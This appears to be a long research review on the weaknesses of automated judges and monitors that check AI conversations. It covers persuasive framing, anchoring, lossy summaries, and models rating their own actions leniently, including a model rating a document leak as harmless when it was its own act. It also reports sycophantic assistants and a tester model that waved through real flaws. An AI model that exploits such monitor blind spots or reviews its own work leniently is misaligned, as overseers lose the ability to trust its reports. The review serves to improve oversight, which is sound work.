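Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the judge not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating fell by 1.36 points, but the judges didn't become consistently less sensitive to wording. For evidence framing, the average gap was 0.72 points under the strict instructions and 0.46 under the standard ones. Making a monitor harsher may therefore cause it to flag more conversations without making it any less responsive to a confident tone.

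This study controlled content less strictly than the mathematics experiment did, because the rewriting models could revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results. A paper that claims less is in some sense a different paper, and a reviewer could reasonably give it a lower contribution score. Li and colleagues also didn't have people review the rewritten papers, so their results don't show whether human reviewers would have done better.

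### Plain explanations as persuasive as rhetoric

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models. Its 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The image, question and answer stayed the same while the accompanying explanation varied.

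Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. A plain explanation lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5. Three language models, two of which were also judges, rated how rhetorical each argument sounded. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with the size of the effect.

The judges also became more willing to accept correct answers, which raises the question of whether the explanations had simply helped them. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out. They combined the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects (CRR) with the share of correct answers that it rejects (IRR):

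$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\right]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A judge with a high d′ is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion c measures how readily the judge accepts any answer, with lower values meaning readier acceptance. Plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average and left d′ about the same, so the judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

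Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the extra correct acceptances nearly offset the extra wrong ones. A developer who checked only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the explanations were harmless.

Cai and colleagues ran the control that the mathematics experiment lacks. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had no relevant content made judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from another question made them much stricter. An explanation therefore makes a judge more lenient only if it supports the particular answer.

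Two judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images, so its resistance may be specific to the main set. GPT-5.4 became more lenient on the main set, rejecting about 27% of wrong answers with a plain explanation and 35.4% without one. Some current judges resist plausible explanations on some tasks, but a recent judge isn't guaranteed to do so.

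Besides its wording, an explanation makes claims about the image, which a judge should consider. The judge could check those claims against the image. In the inheritance conversation, the brother's interpretation of his sister's slow replies is like the explanation, but the reviewer has nothing as good as an image to check it against. The effect was also larger when Cai's team merged the answer and explanation into a single response, which is how claims and reasons appear in a conversation.

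*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) provides newer evidence on individual appeals. In one example, two judges with access to a database both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. The judge that had also received a false expert opinion scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. The example shows that a judge can be misled even with access to the facts, but not how often this happens.

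Hwang's appeals to consistency used sentences that invented earlier verdicts, but an earlier score alone can have a similar effect in real scoring systems. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), by Kapetanovic and colleagues, covers 192,000 evaluations. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, including an earlier score in the judge's background information pulled the new rating towards it.

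### Judges that already have an opinion

A judge can also look resistant to persuasion because it disagrees with the claim. Studies usually change the rhetoric around a fixed claim. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, instead varied the position an argument took and asked models to rate how persuasive it was. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments on subjective questions, harmful claims and misinformation.

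Zahraei and colleagues found that automated judges rated a bare assertion that matched their training above a well-made argument for the other side, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88% of the failures the team analysed, the judge inflated the rating because of what the argument claimed. According to the project page, the models had identified the weakness of these arguments and inflated the scores anyway. The team found the same bias in fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging.

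Researchers trace much of the bias to direct preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns which reply to prefer from pairs of replies. Fine-tuning a model on material about a fictional character also reproduced the bias, which is good evidence that training can cause it.

It is often sensible for an automated judge to rely on what it learned in training. A fact-checker, for example, should be hard to argue out of a well-established fact. But this reliance becomes a problem when the judge has to assess something else, such as how an assistant behaved. Suppose a user talks an assistant into endorsing homeopathy and a monitor flags the conversation. The monitor may have flagged it because the assistant gave way, or only because it was trained to reject the claim. In the second case, it could easily fail to flag an assistant that gave way just as badly to a user whose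 opinion matched the monitor's training.

A monitor has little of this accidental protection when it reads the inheritance conversation, because no model has learned from its training whether this particular sister took the money. The monitor may have picked up general leanings, such as suspicion of relatives who manage an old person's finances or disapproval of accusations without proof, and either could change its verdict. A monitor that does well on conversations about famous falsehoods may therefore do much worse on private disputes, where the assistant, like the monitor, has only the user's account.

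This also complicates the mathematics results. A judge that can solve the problem can check the appeal against its own answer, but the inheritance reviewer has no answer of its own to use this way.

### Appeals that sycophantic conversations already contain

There appears to be no published count of how often each kind of appeal occurs in sycophantic conversations. The inheritance example gives some idea of which kinds can occur without deliberate manipulation.

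Flattery appears at turn 78, but it is aimed at the brother, and even flattery of the judge had little effect in Hwang's main results. The conversation invites pity throughout because the man is grieving. Appeals to pity lowered scores on average in mathematics, but that result may not apply here, because a person's grief is relevant to a family quarrel, while a student's difficulties have no bearing on whether a sum is correct.

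Appeals to the judge's identity as a logical model, or to the effort behind a piece of work, are natural in a message to a grader but would be odd in a conversation about an inheritance. Appeals to expert approval and general agreement fit more easily there, since a user can mention a friend who is a lawyer or say that the whole family agrees. The assistant can also add authority by writing up its suspicions in the style of a legal memo.

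Consistency probably matters more. By turn 62 the assistant treats conclusions from earlier turns as settled and builds on them. Hwang's sentences referred to the judge's own earlier verdicts, which an outside reviewer doesn't have, so the match is only partial. The match is much closer when a model reviews its own conversation in the same session.

The persuasive features that had the largest effects in the newer experiments are also the most ordinary. An assistant that agrees with a user will naturally give plausible reasons, emphasize the evidence that fits and sound increasingly sure. None of this looks like manipulation, and warning the judge about persuasive language might not cover it.

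*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, by Du, Kümpel and colleagues, classifies the ways users express beliefs to models, including tone, markers of certainty and presuppositions. A speaker who presupposes a claim takes it for granted while talking about something else, as the assistant does at turn 62 when it writes about what the sister took. This gives a judge no argument to assess. Neither Hwang's seven appeals nor the six dimensions in the peer-review study isolate presuppositions.

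## What summaries do to the evidence a reviewer sees

A company with millions of conversations can't have people read them all in full, so a reviewer may see only a summary. Clinical supervisors have always worked partly this way, because the therapist tells them about a session they didn't attend.

The comparison between supervision and AI review fits best here, because the reader of a summary depends on what its author chose to pass on. If the assistant writes the summary, it is describing a conversation it took part in, as a therapist does in supervision.

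### What therapists leave out

Training programmes require some direct observation, but *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* notes that supervisors don't always have recordings and still depend heavily on what therapists tell them. Therapists often withhold their clinical mistakes and negative views of clients.

In a survey of 204 trainees, 84.3% said they had withheld something in their most recent supervision session, and the average was 2.68 items. An older survey, mostly of doctoral students, put the share who withheld something above 97%. These figures are less worrying than they sound because the most common item in the first survey was a bad experience of supervision itself, which a supervisor doesn't need to know about to judge the client's treatment. Another survey found behavior closer to sycophancy, with 47% of supervisees admitting that, with moderate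 to high frequency, they told the supervisor what he or she wanted to hear.

Surveys can count only what people know they withheld. *The fate of the clinical interview* instead compared videotapes of 26 patient interviews by medical students with what the students reported in supervision. The students reported 42% of the themes on the tapes and left out 54%. They distorted 37 themes, or about 6%, across 14 of the interviews.

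If 37 themes are 6% of the total, each interview contained more than 20 themes, too many for a student to discuss in one meeting. Some omission was sensible, and the counts don't show how much of it mattered. But omissions were about nine times as common as distortions, and a reviewer who checks each sentence of a summary against the transcript will find only the distortions.

Taping therapy sessions helps supervisors a little. In *Videotape recording of dynamic psychotherapy*, half of the residents at a large clinic taped a session and took the tape to supervision. The supervisors got some diagnostic benefit, but the residents found taping stressful and liked it less afterwards. An AI developer usually has the complete record already but lacks the time to read it.

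### Eighty turns in four sentences

Suppose a model reduces the inheritance conversation to this:

> After his mother's death, the user discovered that his sister had mishandled the estate. The assistant offered support and discussed possible explanations. It helped him recognize a pattern in his sister's behaviour, then drafted a letter setting out his concerns.

Most of this corresponds to something in the transcript, and a reviewer who read only these four sentences would probably approve of the assistant.

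The summary leaves out the care-home fees, which are the only new evidence in the conversation. The omission is reasonable by the usual standards of summarizing, since the fees take up half a sentence in 80 turns.

Compression has made other details vague. "Setting out his concerns" could equally describe a polite request for the accounts or an accusation of theft.

The summary also replaces the brother's voice with a neutral narrator's. In the transcript he suspects his sister, but in the summary he "discovered" what she did. A reader of the transcript can discount the accusation because it comes from an angry brother, but a reader of the summary has no reason to, because the narrator has no stake in the estate.

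Finally, the summary doesn't show that the assistant changed its position, or when, and this is the most damaging loss for a reviewer judging the assistant. To show the change, a summary has to keep both the earlier and the later turn, in order. This one mentions "possible explanations" and a "pattern" as if they were two steps of one careful inquiry.

### How often models make these changes

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four fairly small or old models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare. In the interviews, 8.9% to 13.1%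 of summaries changed the label from negative to neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% changed it from neutral to negative.

In the same experiment, 5.94% of summaries were clearly more similar to the opening third of the text than to the middle. A summary with this bias would make the assistant in the inheritance conversation look better than it was, because its best advice comes at turn 4 and the fees come up at turn 31.

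Summaries also represent rare views poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. Giving a rare view less space can be fair in a survey of opinion, but in the inheritance conversation the innocent explanation is rare only because the sister isn't there to repeat it.

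Summaries also easily lose information about when things happened. *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent* (2026) reports that ordinary summaries by a small model dropped much of the evidence needed to answer questions about time. A larger model might keep more, but it would still have to identify the timing as important.

#### From a limited claim to a general one

In the largest study of overstatement in summaries, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

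Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion of this kind. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the summaries under each of three instructions.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

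Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts overall. For the full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts had written for a medical journal's digest. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found a similar gap in news summaries, with those by language models often containing more framing than human-written ones.

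Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a change of tense may be harmless. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. Still, a developer who adds "be accurate" to a summarizer's instructions shouldn't assume this will help.

#### From hearsay to fact

In conversation, people often express doubt casually, with phrases like "I suppose" or "maybe she was just busy". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost many of these hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones. Some systems remove hedges on purpose. *CIG* (2026), a system that tracks what each speaker contributes to a discussion, instructs its model to record the speaker, claim and turn number but remove hedges and filler. A reviewer reading such a record would see that the assistant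 spoke about a pattern at turn 46, but not how tentatively.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) studied systems that turn conversations into stored notes. In one example, "someone said Alice was promoted" becomes a flat statement that Alice is now an administrator. Among the faulty notes in a labelled sample, this kind of loss accounted for 55% of those from conversational hearsay and 7% of those from business email. These are shares of the faulty notes, so they don't measure how often notes go wrong. They suggest that the risk is greatest where people repeat what they have heard or suspect, as the brother does in most of what he writes.

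Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that many model monitors became more willing to approve risky actions when a summary kept a claim but left out the warning that nobody had verified it.

### Summaries of conversations with mistaken users

None of these experiments used sycophantic conversations. The closest test is in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), which studied memory systems. These systems store notes about a user for later conversations.

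Bensal and colleagues generated short conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. A model then answered a question it would get wrong if it adopted that belief. In some conditions it saw the full conversation, and in others only what a memory system had extracted from it. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model had answered correctly without any context and then switched to the answer that fitted the user's mistake.

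| What the answering model saw | Science and medicine (%) | Moral questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Notes extracted by the memory system Mem0 | 4.3 | 41.0 |
| The same notes with a warning that they may be wrong | 2.4 | 26.5 |
| Notes extracted from both parties' turns | 2.2 | 20.3 |
| Prose summary that keeps both roles | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Mem0 extracted its notes mostly from the user's messages, so the notes kept the user's mistake and left out the assistant's correction. On moral questions, whether the assistant had supported the mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%) made almost no difference. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake, because the retraction was in the user's own words.

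The difference between the summaries and the extracted notes seems to come from what they kept, more than from their length. Bensal and colleagues tried summaries of many different lengths and found no consistent trend, although the summaries did better than the notes at every length. The prose summaries in the table were 15% to 25% as long as the original, about the same as the notes.

Simply adding the assistant's turns often led Mem0 to merge the user's mistake and the assistant's correction into one conflicted belief and attribute all of it to the user. In the inheritance case, a similar error would credit the brother with the sensible list at turn 4 and hide that the assistant later abandoned it.

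The answering model wasn't reviewing anyone's conduct, so these rates don't measure how often a reviewer would clear the assistant. The conversations were also short, with at most four turns from each party. But the experiment shows that notes from a one-sided source can mislead a model more than the conversation they came from.

### Summaries of summaries

Monitoring systems may summarize more than once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes one such system, which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used to monitor for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

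The system starts with one interaction, a full prompt and Claude's reply, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens, recording the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. Another pass combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the types of use and the possible harms. The report cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm. When a report looks worrying and a human reviewer agrees, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of others.

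This approach can detect harm that no single interaction reveals. A click on a website may be a routine test on its own but advertising fraud when repeated thousands of times. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions had not specifically mentioned such attempts. The most harmful behaviour they found, excluding that of known testers, was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

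Members of Anthropic's safety team compared individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These are good results for the team's question, which was about misuse by users. By that standard, a summary of the inheritance conversation could leave out the care-home fees and still count as complete, because the brother isn't misusing anything. A summary that records his intent would also tend to describe the conversation from his point of view.

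The human check works best when a report flags a problem. If a summary makes a bad conversation look ordinary, nobody has a reason to read the original.

#### How a small loss grows

Imagine a system with three stages, which summarizes each block of ten turns, then the whole conversation, then everything the user did that month. Suppose each stage has a 0.7 chance of keeping the care-home fees if the previous stage kept them. The chance that they reach the final report is

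$$P(\text{kept}) = 0.7^3 = 0.343$$

or about 34%. To get this up to 80%, each stage would have to keep the detail about 93% of the time.

The accusation against the sister has much better odds because it comes up repeatedly. Suppose it appears ten times and each mention has the same 34.3% chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.343)^{10} \approx 0.985$$

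The final reader would then nearly always see the accusation but would see the fees about a third of the time, even though no stage favoured the brother.

The numbers are invented, and real stages aren't independent. A detail that survives the first summary may have been prominent enough to survive the next. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models rewrite texts repeatedly and measured how the expressed certainty changed. In medical texts the changes accumulated with each rewrite, as in the calculation above, but in science texts most of the changes happened in the first rewrite.

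*KV-LTM* (2026) cites an audit in which three rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints. If each round lost the same share, each kept about 77% of what remained, not far from the invented figure. In the same audit, a single pass that shrank the text by a factor of about 37 made 60% of the stored facts irrecoverable, so one severe compression can lose as much as several mild ones.

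Developers can avoid some of the repeated loss. *ConCise* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a system should add new notes without rewriting old ones. The 0.7 chance would then apply to the care-home fees only once. But the notes would keep growing, which summarizing was supposed to prevent.

### What a neutral summary removes

There is also a good case for summaries. A summary can state the accusation once, so the reviewer is less likely to believe it because of repetition. Summarizers may also tone down emotional language, since one of the most common changes Alessa and colleagues found was from negative to neutral. A plain list of what the brother claimed, what evidence he had and what the assistant advised might give the reviewer a clearer view than the transcript does.

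A summary would help most if flattery and repetition were the main danger. A one-sided story is harder to neutralize. The brother's account would still be one-sided if it were summarized calmly, and plain arguments also swayed Brenner's students and Cai's judges.

Neutral wording also removes evidence. The praise at turn 78 is a distraction when a reviewer is judging how strong the case against the sister is, but it helps a reviewer decide whether the assistant was sycophantic.

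Bensal's results don't settle the matter. On moral questions, the best summary led to more sycophantic answers than the full conversation did, and on science and medicine they were about equal. But the assistant in those conversations was instructed to be helpful rather than to agree. When the assistant supported the user's mistake, sycophancy on moral questions rose to 15.5% even with the full conversation. The experiment with prose summaries didn't include the more relevant comparison, a role-preserving summary of those supportive conversations.

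### Who should write the summary

The assistant is the closest equivalent of the therapist and probably the worst choice to write the summary. By turn 78 its context is full of its own conclusions, and it may well start the summary by presenting the theft as settled. This is an inference, since the studies above didn't ask a sycophantic assistant to summarize its own conversation. A therapist can at least report what a tape doesn't capture, such as what a silence felt like. The assistant can add little of that kind, because another model can read the same words.

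A separate model reads the conversation as an outsider, and Kim and Khashabi found outsiders harder to persuade. That is a reason to prefer a separate model, but the models that overstated medical findings were also outsiders, so using one doesn't ensure that its summary will keep the hedges or the minority details.

Quoting selected turns avoids changes of voice. If the reviewer receives turns 4, 31, 62 and 78 word for word, including both the brother's messages and the assistant's replies, they can easily see the certainty grow. But choosing the turns is difficult. Someone who knows that turn 31 matters has already done much of the review, and a model that accepts the brother's account might choose his most convincing complaints instead. Adding random turns, as Anthropic's reviewers did with prompts, offers some protection, but a random ten of the 80 would include turn 31 only one time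 in eight. Quotations also keep the flattery that a neutral summary would remove.

A summary with turn numbers and quotations for each important claim combines some of these advantages, but its format also matters. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested 60 claims written in two ways, with the source and degree of certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. When models compressed the claims severely, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Even with labels, both models lost much of the doubt. For the inheritance conversation, the fields might read "claim: the sister took money; source: the brother; status: unverified".

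Developers can also check summaries before reviewers see them. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for conversation summaries that covers who said what, whether tentative remarks remain tentative, and whether conditions and exceptions are kept. The researchers loosened some of its checks because human annotators had accepted summaries with plausible interpretations added at the end. An annotator who accepts such additions might also accept a closing remark that the sister's slow replies suggest concealment.

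## Review in a fresh context

Instead of summarizing the material, a developer can change the session in which a model reviews it. In same-session review, the model's context still includes the conversation in which it produced the material. In fresh-context review, the model starts a new session that contains only the material and the instructions for judging it.

Developers recommend fresh-context review for code. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant, Anthropic advises having a new session check the changes before anyone treats the work as done. The reviewer sees the criteria and the changes, but not the reasoning behind them. Lecture slides from UT Austin give similar advice and add that a new context is "not automatically smarter". It is useful because it contains no earlier approval for the model to agree with.

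There is good evidence that a model judges its own work better in a fresh context. The benefit is smaller for a sycophantic conversation, because the model still has to read the conversation it is reviewing.

### What a new session removes and what it leaves

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a four-step procedure. A user and a model produce a piece of work in one session. The user copies out the finished work without the conversation. The user then gives a new session the work and a standard list of things to check, such as factual errors, contradictions and omissions. Finally, the user takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, and corrects the work.

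Suppose the brother had sent an 81st message asking whether the assistant's advice had been fair to his sister. The assistant's context would contain turns 46, 62 and 78 as its own words, and an honest answer would contradict them. It would also be answering the man it had just praised for seeing through her. A reviewer in a new session would read those turns as someone else's words and wouldn't be replying to the brother.

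A model's earlier replies can influence it even when there is nobody to please. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of data analysis and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its earlier answer that didn't belong in the new code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier answer was left out of its context.

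How much of the persuasion a new session removes depends on the material under review. If it is a Python function, most of the persuasion was in the conversation the user discarded, and the new reviewer gets only the code, perhaps with an overconfident comment. If it is the inheritance transcript, the new reviewer has no commitment to the account but still has to read 80 turns of the brother's story, the repeated accusation and the assistant's growing certainty.

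The developer could instead pass on only the letter from turn 78. That would remove nearly all of the framing, but the reviewer would then read an accusation of theft without knowing about the list at turn 4 or the care-home fees.

A new session doesn't change a model's training, so a model reviewing its own work may still favor the style. Researchers have traced part of this preference to familiarity. Models tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and their own text usually is.

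### The same action in two positions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's position in the session matters. They had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk on a ten-point scale. Two of their four datasets covered the correctness and security of code, and the other two covered computer tasks such as handling email.

In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new context. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared in the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

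The clearest results are for correctness, because the researchers could run software tests to find out which patches (proposed changes to code) worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick one working patch and one failing patch at random, and AUROC is the chance that the working one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

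$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

Here r is the rating. Random ratings give 0.5 and a perfect separation gives 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. So GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order in a new context, and 8 to 11 in 100 when it rated the patches as its own.

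AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. This uneven leniency is worse in a reviewer than uniform leniency because it favors the work that most needs criticism.

Some of the other effects were larger. In one of the code-security tests, the monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when rating its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 in a new context and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal also occurred but was five to ten times less common. Giving the models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

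Khullar and colleagues didn't test conversations with many turns, so their figures can't show how strongly 80 turns of agreement would commit a model. Their closest test to a family quarrel used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models wrote short stories in response and rated how harmful the stories were, and the shift towards leniency tended to be largest when a model rated its own. Results were inconsistent for essays that the rating models had not written. In one ranking, only three of the ten models became more lenient when the essay was presented as their own.

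#### Why telling the model who wrote it did little

The researchers also tried stating outright who wrote an insecure patch. They kept the patch in the user's message and attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to no one. Each model's average rating typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across the three versions.

A likely reason is that such a statement only adds a claim about the patch. The model still receives the patch as something a user wants inspected, and it has no earlier reply to stay consistent with. When the patch is in the model's own last turn, a low rating would contradict what it just did. Khullar and colleagues similarly suggest that producing an action works as a commitment, but they leave the mechanism to future research.

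Position explains only part of the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in layouts that presented them as Claude's own work, AUROC stayed at 0.99. The code tests showed little bias unless the model had written the patch itself, so models must be responding to something about their own work. In the computer tasks, some bias remained even for actions the rating model had not produced.

For the inheritance conversation, this means a developer needn't hide which model the assistant was. Presenting the transcript as a document matters much more, which fits Kim and Khashabi's results.

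An ordinary test can therefore miss the problem. A developer who tests a same-session monitor on stored examples from other models might measure 0.99, then deploy it and get 0.89 when it monitors its own work.

### Finding planted errors

Song tested the procedure on whole documents. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 10 Python functions, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. One function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited a technical standard to the wrong company.

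The same model then reviewed every piece in four ways. In the session that had the production history, it reviewed the piece either once or twice, with its first review visible the second time. In a new session, it reviewed the piece either with no other material or as a subagent (a helper model with its own context) that also received the original request.

Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them and is high only if both are:

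$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Type of review | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session with the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

(Song averaged the F1 scores of individual reviews, so they differ slightly from what the formula gives for the averages in the table.)

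The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh review beat all three alternatives. In the revised version, only the fresh review's advantage over the repeated same-session review is statistically significant (p = .004). Its advantages over the subagent (p = .057) and a single same-session review (p = .26) may be due to chance.

The claims changed because Song went back to the records. In one of the three runs of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can confirm that they are unedited model output. Song excluded that run. Including it would have made all three comparisons significant. The fresh review also ranked first in only one of the three runs, and it tied with the repeated review in the last run.

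Even the surviving result might be explained by language, because the model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh reviews in English. It may reason better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores. The language difference could therefore have biased the comparison in either direction.

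Song concludes that a second look should take place in a fresh session. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because no condition added a fresh review after a same-session review. It supports the narrower claim that one fresh review did better than two reviews in the same session.

All the scores are low. The average fresh review reported 4.5 problems and found 1.4 of the five planted errors. The matching program may partly explain this, since it relied on location and shared keywords. Reviewers would also have lost points for reporting real errors that nobody had planted. There were no human reviewers for comparison.

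Song's study has one author and used one model, so Khullar's experiment, which held the action constant across ten models, is better evidence that position matters. Song's fresh reviewers also had much less to read. By Song's estimate, a production session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the finished piece and the instructions are about 5,000, so part of any benefit could come from the shorter text. A monitor that receives the whole inheritance transcript doesn't get that part of the benefit.

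### Asking the reviewer to look again

A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), examined whether a longer exchange between reviewer and author would find more errors in the same 30 pieces. After a first review, another new session reviewed the piece again. It saw the piece alone, the piece with the first reviewer's questions, or the piece with both the questions and the answers.

A single fresh review had an F1 of 37.6%, compared with 26.3% to 30.3% for the versions with another round. The extra round raised recall from 53% to 59–62% but lowered precision from 30% to 17–20%. Reviewers apparently ran out of errors they could find and kept reporting problems anyway. According to Song, the single review scored higher than in the original experiment because of a better matching program, which shows how much these numbers depend on the scoring.

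Whether that is a bad trade depends on the purpose of the review. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while a company looking for a few dangerous conversations may accept several false alarms to catch one more. The paper also cites the original experiment's older figure of 24.6% for a single same-session review. It treats the fresh session's advantage over that review as established, which the revised version no longer does.

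In the pilot for this follow-up, reviewers who received the questions and answers began to criticise the answers instead of the document, a problem that bears directly on reviewing transcripts. In one case, three of four new findings were about the exchange. Telling reviewers to leave the exchange alone reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

A reviewer reading a transcript may similarly drift from judging the assistant's conduct to judging the quarrel it discussed. For example, a reviewer asked whether the assistant misled the brother could end up deciding whether his sister is a thief. Song's experiment doesn't test this, but it shows that instructions may not be enough to keep a reviewer on the task.

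Song recommends using extra computing time for separate fresh reviews and keeping only the findings that appear in at least two of three. This raised F1 slightly, to 39.3%. Voting should reduce random errors, but not a framing effect that all three reviewers share.

#### Too many findings, or too much forgiveness

In the Claude Code documentation, Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. Anthropic advises asking the reviewer to flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

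A separate reviewer can also be too lenient. In a March 2026 post, an engineer at Anthropic describes a system in which one model built applications and another tested them. In early runs, the tester found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to compare the tester's judgements with their own and rewrite its instructions over several rounds before the grades seemed reasonable.

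The engineer still found it far easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. This is one person's experience with software, and the tester could check the work by clicking through the running application, whereas the inheritance reviewer can't phone the solicitor. But the account suggests that a new session can remove a model's attachment to its work without making it strict.

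### Tests on conversations

Nobody appears to have compared same-session and fresh-context review of sycophantic conversations. In the closest tests, Anthropic examined whether a newer model changes course when it takes over a conversation from an older one. These tests used a technique called prefilling, in which the new model reads the old model's replies as its own.

Anthropic tested its late-2025 models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which an older model might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. But when these models took part in simulated conversations from the beginning, they scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1.

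The rates are low partly because Anthropic didn't select conversations for inappropriate replies, so some may have needed no correction. Training also matters. Anthropic says it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree that users could find excessive. Models also don't always continue in the way they replied earlier. When the conversations involved mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time.

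Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) repeats the test with conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were less sycophantic than their predecessors. Anthropic had trained both on invented relationship problems but doesn't claim that this caused the improvement, since much else changes between model generations.

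In all of these tests, a model continues a conversation rather than judging it. A model might keep comforting the brother and still judge its own advice accurately if someone asked. The tests make it plausible that a model would review a sycophantic conversation poorly in the same session, but they don't measure how poorly, or how much a new session would help.

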